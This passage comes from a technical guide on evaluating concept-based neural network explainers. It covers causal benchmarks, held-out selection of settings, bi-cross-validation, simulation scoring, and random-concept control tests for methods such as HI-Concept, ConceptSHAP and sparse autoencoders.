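Most of the explainers that Abraham and colleagues tested, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple matching method. To estimate the effect of worse food, the matching method finds another review that describes bad food but is otherwise similar, and compares the two predictions. The comparison somewhat favored the matching method because it used information about which quality would change and how, which TCAV and ConceptSHAP lacked.

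Deleting a concept most closely resembles an edit that removes every mention of it. When crowdworkers removed all mention of food from a review, BERT's rating fell by 0.82 stars if the review had praised the food and rose by 1.00 if it had criticized it. With equal numbers of both kinds of review, the average change is +0.09 stars, while the average size of the change is 0.91. A user who averages signed changes could therefore miss one of the most influential concepts in the data.

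Human edits only approximate what the reviewer would have written after a different meal. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating texts from explicit causal models. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms and job applicants' personal statements. Equations determine how the concepts influence one another, and GPT-4o writes a text from the resulting concept values. After changing a concept, the researchers recompute everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and author profile. Changing an applicant's gender can therefore also change their education and work experience.

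Toker and colleagues measured how often each method correctly judged which of two changes would affect a prediction more. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The best method, which matches texts with similar activations in a network fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.74. Asking a language model to write the edited text scored only 0.49, though it had beaten matching on CEBaB in earlier work. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which helps on CEBaB but not on *LIBERTy*. A method that removes a concept's linear traces from the activations scored 0.46, on the symptom data alone.

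ConceptSHAP was tested only on ranking concepts by overall influence. For the model Qwen-2.5 on the nurse interviews, the three most influential concepts were gender, department and age, but ConceptSHAP ranked gender, race and seniority highest. It also found only one of the top three for DeBERTa on the symptom data. The best matching method found all three for DeBERTa and two of the three for Qwen-2.5.

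Deletion can disagree with *LIBERTy* without being wrong. *LIBERTy*'s reference effects include gender's indirect influence through education, whereas deleting a gender concept at one layer leaves the education described in the text unchanged. The texts are also synthetic, and neither benchmark includes HI-Concept.

Both benchmarks use concepts chosen in advance, but a user can test a concept found by an explainer in the same way. The user can write pairs of texts that differ only in the feature the concept is supposed to represent, then check whether the concept's score and the network's prediction both change. If the edits change the prediction but deleting the concept doesn't, another concept may carry the same information. If deletion changes the prediction but the edits don't, the concept may have the wrong name, or its impact may come from the surrogate or from unnatural activations.

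## Choosing settings on held-out data

A user who tries 24 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the best score will usually overestimate how good it is, because its score is partly due to luck. Holding some examples out of the fitting corrects for this only if the user reports the score on examples that weren't used to pick the combination.

### Dividing the examples

The procedure uses four separate sets of examples:

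1. Fit the explainer on the fitting set, once for each combination of settings and each seed.
2. Score every fit on the selection set, and choose the settings.
3. Name the chosen explainer's concepts by looking at examples from the naming set.
4. Compute the final results on the test set, once, and report them whatever they are.

Any choice that depends on scores belongs in step 2, including how to filter out weak concepts, where to set display cut-offs and when to stop training. If the user tries another threshold after a disappointing test result, they have used the test set for selection and need new examples to get an unbiased final result.

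The naming set is kept separate from the test set because a name nearly always fits the examples that inspired it. Suppose a user reads the ten film reviews that score highest on a concept, notices that most of them complain about the ending, and calls the concept "bad endings". Those ten reviews can't show whether the name is right, so the user has to check whether high-scoring reviews in the test set complain about the ending more often than low-scoring ones.

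Each input should be kept whole when the data is divided into fitting and selection sets. If patches of one photograph end up in both sets, the explainer will seem to generalise when it has only been tested on a photograph used to fit it. Reviews of the same film should also stay in one set, because a concept that responds to the film's title could otherwise be mistaken for a general one.

The selection and test sets should contain only inputs the network was not trained on. A network usually makes few mistakes on its training examples, so they provide little evidence of how well the explainer accounts for mistakes.

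The required size of these sets depends on the size of the difference the user wants to detect. A proportion p measured on n inputs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a recovering accuracy of 90%, this is 1.3 percentage points with 500 inputs and 0.4 with 5,000, so a selection set of 500 is too small to reliably distinguish two settings that differ by one point.

### The grid search behind HI-Concept

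Zhao and colleagues write that they chose HI-Concept's default settings through a grid search, but they don't say which data they used to score the settings. They list only a training set and a test set for each dataset, and they define impact and recovering accuracy as averages over the test set. The published version also omits which data they used.

They list 37,500 film reviews for training and 2,500 for testing, but elsewhere describe IMDB as a dataset of about 50,000, so the remaining 10,000 could have served as a selection set. The 48,000 training and 12,000 test images make up the full set of 60,000 synthetic images, and the 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles make up the whole standard AG-News dataset. Any selection set for these two must therefore have come from the listed training or test data.

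Using held-out data matters most when choosing λ_c, the weight of the causal term, because it is the only setting that Zhao and colleagues tell users to tune. They raised it only for BERT on the film reviews, presumably because of a result they saw there. If that result came from the 2,500 test reviews, the reported impact for this run is somewhat too high.

The filter that deletes concepts with near-zero impact raises the same issue. If Zhao and colleagues measured impact on the test set, the explainer had an advantage on that set that it wouldn't have on new reviews.

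A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of tuning. Zhao and colleagues report that HI-Concept's settings, apart from the threshold, also worked best for ConceptSHAP. They don't say how many alternatives they tried for either method.

### Why reconstruction error can't choose m

With PCA, the error in reconstructing the activations of held-out inputs never rises as the number of concepts, m, increases, so its lowest point cannbe used to choose m. In many other statistical models, held-out error falls at first and then rises as the model begins to fit noise, and the lowest point marks the best size.

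To see why, let x be the activation of a new input after subtracting the training average. PCA's directions v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The concept scores are the inner products v₁·x, v₂·x and so on, and the rebuilt activation is the sum of the directions multiplied by their scores. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error that remains is

error(m) = ‖x‖² − (v₁·x)² − (v₂·x)² − … − (v_m·x)²

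PCA's first m directions stay the same when the user asks for m + 1. Adding a concept therefore subtracts a square, (v_{m+1}·x)², from the error, so the error never rises on any input, including held-out ones. It reaches zero when there are as many concepts as units.

This argument holds even if the directions are meaningless. In BERT's 768-dimensional layers, a random direction removes on average 1/768 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.13%. Holding out inputs doesn't help, because the explainer computes the scores from the same activation it then rebuilds.

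Other explainers also use the new input when reconstructing it. K-means assigns it to the nearest centre, while matrix factorisation, as Poché and colleagues describe it, searches for the scores that best rebuild the new activation from the fixed concept directions. These methods' concepts aren't nested, so increasing m can raise the error on a particular input. The average error still tends to fall, because more concepts give the method more ways to match the input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests showed that a sparse autoencoder with a lower error can even have worse features.

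The elbow method doesn't remove the difficulty, because a user may see a bend in the curve even when the data are pure noise. Owen and Perry (2009) point out in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* that a plot of the strength of each PCA direction slopes downwards even when all the true strengths are equal.

### Hiding inputs and units together

Owen and Perry's remedy is to hide some of the units as well as some of the inputs, so that the explainer has to predict numbers it hasn't seen. Imagine the activations as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The user divides it into four blocks:

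- A: new inputs, hidden units
- B: new inputs, visible units
- C: training inputs, hidden units
- D: training inputs, visible units

The explainer finds m directions in D alone. The prediction for A is

Â = B D_m⁺ C

where D_m is the best approximation of D using m directions, and D_m⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent of dividing by D_m. In other words, the user fits m concepts to the visible units, uses the training inputs to learn how the hidden units depend on the concept scores, and then predicts the hidden units of the new inputs from their visible ones. Owen and Perry prove that the prediction is exact if the whole table has exactly m underlying directions and D contains all of them.

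Here is a small table with one real concept, which activates units 1 and 2 in the ratio 2 to 5. The other numbers are noise.

| | Unit 1 (hidden) | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Training input 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Training input 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The task is to predict the 2 in the top left corner. Block D has two directions, with strengths of 10 and 0.1. With m = 1, the prediction is 5 × 4 / 10 = 2, which is correct. With m = 2, a second term, 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.6, raises the prediction to 2.6. The second direction is only noise, and dividing by its strength of 0.1 magnifies the noise tenfold.

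| m | Squared error in rebuilding the new input | Squared error on the hidden value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.09 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The ordinary held-out error (computed here without subtracting the average) favours two concepts, while the error on the hidden value correctly favours one.

The user divides both the inputs and the units into groups, hides each combination in turn and adds up the errors. This tends to select too many directions if too little is hidden and too few if too much is hidden. In Owen and Perry's simulations, hiding half the inputs and half the units worked well. That requires two groups of each, and so four fits for every value of m.

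Hiding inputs and units separately isn't enough. Owen and Perry describe an older method that runs one analysis without the hidden number's row and another without its column, then combines the two. Its errors typically keep falling as m grows, so users had to correct them with what Owen and Perry call awkward adjustments. The method also uses the original data to choose the sign of each term, so the number it predicts isn't fully hidden.

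The remedy can miss isolated features. If a table is all zeros except for a single 1, the rest of the table can't be used to predict the 1, so using one direction does no better than using none. Owen and Perry consider this useful protection against outliers. But for the same reason, the remedy could miss a concept that depends on one unit or appears in only a few inputs. With PCA, the user can reduce the dependence on single units by first applying a random rotation to the activations, which spreads every concept over all the columns without changing the analysis.

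Owen and Perry extend the method to non-negative factorisation and note that k-means has the same mathematical form. The method is less suitable for sparse autoencoders because their dictionaries usually have more features than the layer has units, so the number of underlying directions does not usefully limit dictionary width.

Even where the method applies, it estimates how many directions the activations support, not how many a person needs to understand the predictions. For a layer of BERT, the estimate could easily be in the hundreds. It is most useful as an upper limit on the number of concepts in PCA or factorisation, since any more would mostly describe noise.

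### Better prediction with less readable topics

Even when a held-out measure does penalise overfitting, the settings that score best on it may give concepts that people find hard to understand. Topic-model researchers faced a similar choice years before concept explainers existed, and their work is a reason to take this risk seriously.

A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic assigns a probability to every word. The user must choose the number of topics. Researchers commonly compared models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the words of documents that weren't used to train it.

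Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether this measure favours topics that make sense to people. They fitted three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 articles from the New York Times and 10,000 from Wikipedia, holding out 20% of each collection. To measure how coherent a topic was, they took its five most probable words, added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked eight people to pick the odd one out. The intruder is easy to spot if the five words belong together. In one political topic, seven of the eight people picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own five words.

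The held-out likelihood improved with every increase in the number of topics, for all three kinds of model and both collections. People's performance tended to get worse as the likelihood improved. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that often occur together, generally had the best likelihood, but people were worst at spotting the intruders in its topics. Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they get more fine-grained.

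Chang and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the correlated topic model's result. The intruder may have come from a topic closely related to the one shown, which would make it harder to spot even if the topic shown was coherent. This wouldn't explain why another model, pLSI, also did worse in tests with people as the number of topics grew.

A topic model has no network to explain, so the finding may not fully apply to concept explainers, but it is still a good reason not to choose m by a predictive score alone. The intruder test also works for concepts. The user can show people the five words that most activate a concept, mixed with one word from another concept, and ask them to pick out the intruder. A random guess would be right one time in six.

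### Choosing m by simulation

Poché and colleagues measure how useful an explanation is by having a language model predict the classifier's outputs, a method called simulation. The language model, GPT-4o-mini in most of their experiments, first reads a description of the task and a list of the important concepts for each class. It then reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 more. It gets no explanations for the second 20, because they could reveal the classifier's predictions. The score is the share of the language model's predictions that match the classifier's.

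The classifier had misclassified half of the texts, so a language model that ignored the explanation and labelled every text correctly would match the classifier on only about half of them.

The researchers tried m values of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500, although factorisation and one other method sometimes ran out of time at the higher values. They chose the best m for each combination of dataset and method using two sets of 40 texts, each with 20 to learn from and 20 to predict. Their reported results come from five other sets. This follows the procedure of choosing on one set and reporting on another, and the description is clearer than that of HI-Concept's grid search.

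The best m was often very high. Poché and colleagues explain that they showed the language model only the most important concepts, so a large m didn't make the explanation long. These values are unsuitable for someone who plans to show the reader every concept.

Non-negative factorisation ranked first overall. PCA and a closely related method ranked below giving no explanation, although the related method did better on several standard measures of how well concepts preserve the network's information. These results are similar to those for topic models, but not identical. Across all methods, simulation scores rose with measures of faithfulness and fell with measures of complexity.

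The explanations had no detectable effect when the prompts used real class names such as "surgeon", apparently because the language model solved the task without them, but they clearly helped when the names were replaced with labels such as "Class_0". A user who chooses m by simulation should therefore hide the class names, since scores from prompts with real names would mostly add noise.

Simulation by a language model cost Poché and colleagues only about $7 for more than 24,000 prompts. They caution that no one has shown that people would rank the methods the same way. Two versions of Gemini gave similar rankings, so the result is less likely to be specific to GPT-4o-mini.

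### How much too good the winner looks

Two sets of 20 predictions give 40 scored predictions for each value of m. Suppose all seven values have a true accuracy of 0.5, with independent errors. The standard error of each measured accuracy is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079. The highest of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured accuracy will average about 0.5 + 1.35 × 0.079 = 0.61, which is 0.11 too high.

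The bias grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions:

| Equally good settings | 40 predictions | 400 predictions | 4,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.011 |
| 24 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.020 |

These figures are close to a worst case. If one setting is clearly better than the rest, it will usually be chosen because it is better, and its score will be less inflated. The errors are also rarely independent, because all the settings are tested on the same texts and a difficult text lowers all their scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the bias for seven settings and 40 predictions falls from 0.11 to 0.08. Poché and colleagues may also have pooled several classifiers and prompts when choosing m, which would reduce the bias further.

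Their reported results avoid the bias because the five other sets played no part in the choice. The choice may still be poor. With a standard error of 0.079, an m with a true accuracy of 0.55 will often score below one with a true accuracy of 0.50. Improving the choice requires a larger selection set, since a separate test set only removes the bias from the final score.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of this bias for HI-Concept. Suppose its grid search compared 24 equally good settings on the test set. For BERT on the film reviews, with a recovering accuracy of about 93% and 2,500 test reviews, the highest score would overstate accuracy by about one percentage point. For AG-News, with a recovering accuracy of 99.9% and 7,600 test articles, the bias would be less than a tenth of a point. Selection on the test set therefore can't explain much of HI-Concept's lead of more than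 six points over ConceptSHAP in recovering accuracy on AG-News.

A test set doesn't correct for luck with the seed. If a setting won HI-Concept's grid search because the single seed happened to suit it, the fitted explainer is good and will do well on new data too. But the same setting with another seed may produce a worse explainer.

### Comparing explanations from two halves of the data

A high score doesn't show that the explanation would be the same on other examples. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by splitting the images in two.

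Their method explains one kind of behaviour at a time, such as a network's misclassification of trucks. For each image, it looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve the prediction and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. It then counts how often each set occurs. For the trucks that a ResNet-18 misclassified, removing "civic" (presumably the car) changed the prediction on 75% of the images, removing "van" on 65% and "taxi" on 55%.

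To measure stability, Canizales and colleagues randomly divide the images of a behaviour into two halves and list the K most frequent explanations in each. K here is the length of the list, not the neighbourhood size. The overlap is the number of explanations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of five share four explanations, they contain six different explanations in total, so the overlap is 4/6 = 0.67. If they share three, it is 3/7 = 0.43.

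They computed the overlap for lists of one to five explanations and found that the most frequent explanations were stable in most cases, for both correct and incorrect classifications. They argue that this can't be due to chance, because there are thousands of possible explanations. Longer explanations tended to overlap less, partly because two explanations that differ in a single concept count as entirely different.

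High overlap shows that the result doesn't depend on which images were sampled, but the result could still be wrong, because a method that makes the same mistake on every image will make it in both halves. Both halves also used the same list of 150 to 300 candidate concepts and the same technique for removing them, so the test can't show whether a different list would have changed the explanations. Most of the misclassification behaviours had fewer than 100 images, which leaves fewer than 50 in each half.

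The same test works for explainers that find their own concepts. The user ranks the concepts by impact in each half of the selection set and compares the top five. But the overlap depends heavily on m. With m = 5, the top five are always the same five concepts, so the overlap is 1 even if the rankings are random. Random rankings give an average overlap of 0.35 with m = 10, 0.15 with m = 20 and 0.07 with m = 40. A user who picked the setting with the highest overlap would nearly always choose the smallest m, so it is better to compare each overlap with the average for random rankings at the same m.

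This comparison keeps the fitted concepts fixed and tests only their ranking. To test the concepts, the user would have to fit the explainer separately to each half of the fitting set and match the two sets of concepts, as when comparing two seeds.

### A worked selection

Suppose that someone wants to explain a BERT model that classifies film reviews, and has 50,000 reviews, of which BERT saw 25,000 in training. The user divides them as follows, keeping all the reviews of each film together:

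| Set | Reviews | Seen by BERT in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 37,500 | 25,000 |
| Selection | 5,000 | None |
| Naming | 2,500 | None |
| Test | 5,000 | None |

The user fits the explainer HI-Concept with four values of m (5, 10, 20 and 40), three thresholds β (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and two values of λ_c (1 and 3). That makes 24 combinations, or 120 fits with five seeds each. Zhao and colleagues report 227.2 seconds per fit for this number of reviews, so the 120 fits would take about 7.6 hours.

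On AG-News, where a fit takes 2,242.1 seconds, the same search would take about 75 hours. A faster plan is to fit each combination once, then fit the best six with five new seeds each. This takes 54 fits, or about 34 hours. The final comparison should use only the new seeds, because the first fits of those six were probably lucky. These times are for ten concepts, so fits with 40 may take longer.

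Before looking at any scores, the user writes down the rule for choosing:

1. Discard any combination whose average recovering accuracy on the selection set is below 95%.
2. Among the rest, find the combination with the highest average simulation accuracy, and calculate the standard error of that average across its five seeds.
3. Choose the combination with the fewest concepts whose average is within one standard error of the highest. If several have the same m, take the one whose concepts agree best between seeds.

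Step 3 is the one-standard-error rule, a common rule of thumb in statistics. The highest average is probably partly due to luck, so a slightly lower average isn't good evidence that a setting is worse. A shorter list of concepts is also easier to read.

To measure simulation accuracy, the user hides the class names, as Poché and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues' BERT model classified 89% of film reviews correctly, so a similar model would misclassify about 540 of the 5,000 selection reviews. That is enough for 20 prompts, each with 40 reviews, half of which are misclassified. These prompts give 400 scored predictions per fit. The 120 fits need 2,400 prompts, which would cost about 70 cents at the prices Poché and colleagues paid.

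The scores below are invented, and the table shows only six of the 24 combinations. Each score is an average over five seeds.

| m | β | λ_c | Recovering accuracy | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 3 | 93.1% | 0.690 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 97.2% | 0.670 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1 | 96.8% | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 96.1% | 0.662 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 96.5% | 0.655 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 95.3% | 0.631 |

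The combination with 40 concepts has the highest simulation accuracy, but it fails the first step because its surrogate disagrees too often with BERT's predictions. The best remaining combination has 20 concepts and an average accuracy of 0.670. Its five seeds scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.64, 0.69 and 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.024 and a standard error of 0.024 / √5 = 0.011. Any average within one standard error of the best, or at least 0.659, is close enough. The smallest m that qualifies is 10, with β = 0.2 and λ_c = 1.

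The standard error across seeds doesn't include the variation that comes from which reviews are in the selection set. To measure this, the user can draw 20 prompts at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, apply the rule again, and do this a thousand times. This requires no new fits. If the rule picks ten concepts in 900 of the draws, the choice is fairly secure. If it picks 5, 10 and 20 about equally often, there isn't enough data to choose between them, and the user might as well use whichever number is easiest to read.

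Five fitted explainers now share the chosen settings, and the user needs to pick one to show readers. A sensible choice is the one whose concepts most closely match those of the other four. The user picks it before opening the test set, then uses the naming set to name its ten concepts.

Finally, the user scores all five explainers on the test set. Suppose their average simulation accuracy is 0.651 and their average recovering accuracy is 95.8%. The drop in simulation accuracy from 0.662 to 0.651 is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.025 from the 400 predictions alone. To judge whether 0.651 is good, the user also has to run the simulation on the same test reviews without an explanation. If the language model then scores 0.58, the explanation has helped, but if it scores 0.65, the concepts gave it no useful information about the network, however well they scored in the search.

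If the recovering accuracy on the test set were 94.6%, below the 95% limit, the user should report that figure and keep the explainer. Choosing another combination of settings would then require a new test set.

The report should give the size of each set, how the user divided the examples, the rule for choosing a combination, and whether that rule was fixed in advance. It should list all 24 combinations with the average and spread of their scores, including any that failed to fit, because a reader who sees only the chosen one can't tell how many others were tried or how much worse they scored. It should show the chosen combination's selection and test scores next to the score for no explanation. It should also give a separate test result for the concept names, such as how often a person who knows only a concept's name can tell high-scoring test reviews from low-scoring ones.

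## Control tests with random and planted concepts

A good score on held-out data shows that the surrogate reproduces the network's predictions on new inputs, but not that the concepts are meaningful. A flexible surrogate can also score well with random directions in place of the concepts.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations a and b, and the network predicts "cat" whenever a is positive. A user picks two directions at random, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and calls them concepts. Their scores are s₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b and s₂ = 0.8a − 0.6b. The network uses neither direction, but 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ = a, so a mapping g that learns this sum reproduces every prediction. Completeness and recovering accuracy will be perfect on any test set.

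A control test runs the same analysis on a case where the user already knows what the result should be. The simplest control is to refit the surrogate with random concepts. Suppose a film-review network is right 90% of the time, and the surrogate is right 89% of the time with fitted concepts and 85% with the same number of random ones. Ordinary completeness is (0.89 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.98. Replacing chance accuracy (0.5) with the random-concept accuracy (0.85) gives (0.89 − 0.85) / (0.9 − 0.85) = 0.8, which measures what the choice of concepts added. If random concepts do almost as well as the network, m is too large or g too flexible for the score to be useful.

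### SURF and its random-concept check

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the concepts to the prediction. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum:

output for class i = sum over the concepts of (importance for class i × concept score)

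The sum has no weights to train, and it uses the importances that the reader sees.

SURF compares this output with the network's on every class in two ways. The logit error is the average absolute difference between the logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, averaged over inputs. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, they agree on the top class, but the probability error is 0.2.

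To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. Its final layer is linear, so each logit is the inner product of the activations with that class's weight vector, plus a constant. This allows a perfect explanation in which each class has one concept, its weight vector scaled to length 1, and the vector's original length is the importance. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concept vectors too. Scores should get worse at each step.

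The table gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the network chose the same class, followed by the probability error.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%; 0.000 | 97.5%; 0.862 | 1.3%; 0.883 |
| ICE | 100%; 0.000 | 100%; 0.000 | 3.3%; 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.02%; 0.865 | 9.02%; 0.865 | 97.6%; 0.125 |

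ICE's surrogate detected the random concepts, but randomising the importances can't change its result because it doesn't use them when it rebuilds the activations from the concept scores.

ConceptSHAP's surrogate ranked the explanations backwards, with 97.6% agreement for random concepts and 9.02% for perfect ones. Only its logit error, 168.2 with random concepts and 1.97 with perfect ones, showed that something was wrong. The 97.6% shows how much a trained mapping can extract from meaningless directions. The 9.02% is probably a training failure, because some mapping g reproduces the network exactly from the perfect concepts as long as no class's weight vector is a combination of the others. Kumar and Ahuja began training at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for their optimiser. When they trained the mapping with a different loss, agreement was about 6% for both the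 perfect and the random explanation.

They also gave the mapping one concept score at a time, whereas Yeh and colleagues give it all the scores together. The check therefore shows that a learned surrogate can be badly misleading, but not that the completeness values Yeh and colleagues published are wrong.

SURF passed the check, but partly because the perfect explanation has the same form as SURF's own formula. With random importances, its probability error also rose almost as much as with random concepts, even though the surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time. A likely reason is the scale of the importances. For example, if the network's logits for three classes are 6, 2 and 1, and every importance is ten times too small, the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The classes are in the right order and the relative importances are correct, but the probability error is 0.54.

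### How existing explainers scored

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven explainers on the same ResNet-50, with five concepts per class. The seven include CDISCO, MCD and HU-MCD. CDISCO takes its directions from a singular value decomposition, MCD represents each concept by several directions, and HU-MCD is a version of MCD that finds concepts in image segments.

| Explainer | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
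|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of these explainers is faithful. CRAFT's two SURF errors are about the same as those of the fully random explanation, which had a logit error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883. But CRAFT's surrogate chose the same class as the network on 90.6% of images, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation's surrogate, so CRAFT's concepts clearly carry information.

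Part of the problem may be that the explainers' importances are in different units. ICE uses TCAV scores and CRAFT uses shares of variance, and neither is meant to be multiplied by a concept score to give a logit. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the inner products of the class weights with the concept directions, which suits SURF's formula. A fairer comparison would fit one multiplier per explainer on the selection set before measuring the errors. Kumar and Ahuja point to another cause, that most of these methods find a class's concepts only in images of that class and then have to score images of every other class.

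The SAE also did best on the task of estimating age from photographs of faces. Its surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO's surrogate. The network's own average error was 5.14 years.

Users can also choose m with SURF by fitting the explainer with more and more concepts and stopping where the errors level off. In the experiment, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. The SAE improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four hardly improved or got worse. A flat curve for those four doesn't justify a small m, because their error is high at every m.

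This criterion is a form of the elbow method, with the advantage that extra concepts don't automatically lower the error. It would detect importances that don't fit the concepts, and a number of concepts m at which additional concepts contribute nothing to the output. It would miss near-duplicates, because two copies of a concept, each with half the importance, give the same sum as a single copy with all of it.

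### The case for a richer surrogate

SURF applies only to the final linear layer. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network isn't a weighted sum, so a linear surrogate can reject concepts that are exactly right. For example, suppose the odd-number network has two features and all four combinations are equally common. The weighted sum (plus a constant) with the smallest squared error is 0.5 for every input, so the two correct concepts look useless. A surrogate that passes rebuilt activations through the network's own upper layers can represent this relation.

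The surrogate of Yeh and colleagues, which keeps those layers, tests whether the concepts contain the information the network needs for its prediction. SURF tests whether a reader could work out the prediction from the concepts and their importances. Both tests are reasonable. At an intermediate layer, the practical choice is to keep the richer surrogate and always report its scores with random and fitted concepts side by side. The random concepts should match the fitted ones in number, threshold and training time, since differences in those settings could otherwise explain the gap between the scores.

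### Explainers applied to untrained networks

Another control randomises the network and leaves the explainer unchanged. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature from its strongest examples, then judged whether words marked in texts fitted the description.

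The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network's input contained no information about which word it was.

A random network still passes on information about its input. If one word produces a distinctive pattern of activations, an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the description "responds to this word" will be correct. The high scores are accurate, but they provide little evidence about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

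To find a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones, they tried the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, while in random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. But it was consistently high in the test with new random vectors, where the features meant nothing, so it is useful only together with the description score.

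This control can reveal a layer that is too early, where the concepts mostly repeat the words of the input. It is less useful for choosing an SAE's width and sparsity. Heap and colleagues got similar results on Pythia-160M with SAEs 16 to 128 times as wide as the layer and with 16 or 32 active features, so adjusting these settings is unlikely to make the description score informative.

### Explainers with random parts

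In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained network unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the decoder vectors change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

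| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing here uses only the single best feature for each property. Guessing scores 0.5, so the SAE with a fixed decoder achieved 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing (0.192 out of 0.221). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it scored this well because the dictionary is so large that some of its 73,728 features will match almost any property by chance. The gap of 0.029 between the two SAEs is about as large as the trained SAE's variation between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.026). Probing is therefore a poor way to choose between two settings whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

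The editing test swaps feature values between texts, for instance to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at the intended change and success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the random versions scored 0.491 to 0.509. The scores are close because editing barely works with any of them.

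Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Over three layers and two types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and it always explained more variance. The best-performing baseline also isn't very random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, compared with a typical chance cosine of about 0.02 in this layer. Still, a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the learned component to at most 0.31, lowered the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

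A random control should randomize the part of the model that the metric depends on. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features depend on when the features are active, which the encoder determines. When the decoder was kept near its random initialization, the average description score was 0.88, almost the same as the trained SAE's 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

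The researchers recommend training all three versions on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds if possible, and reporting the gap on each metric separately. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. These controls can reveal a width so large that chance matches account for the probing score. They would miss an L0 that is somewhat too low, because an SAE with mixed features can still easily outscore a random one.

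### Planted concepts

With planted concepts, the user builds the data and so knows what the explainer should find. The synthetic shape images of Yeh and colleagues are an example.

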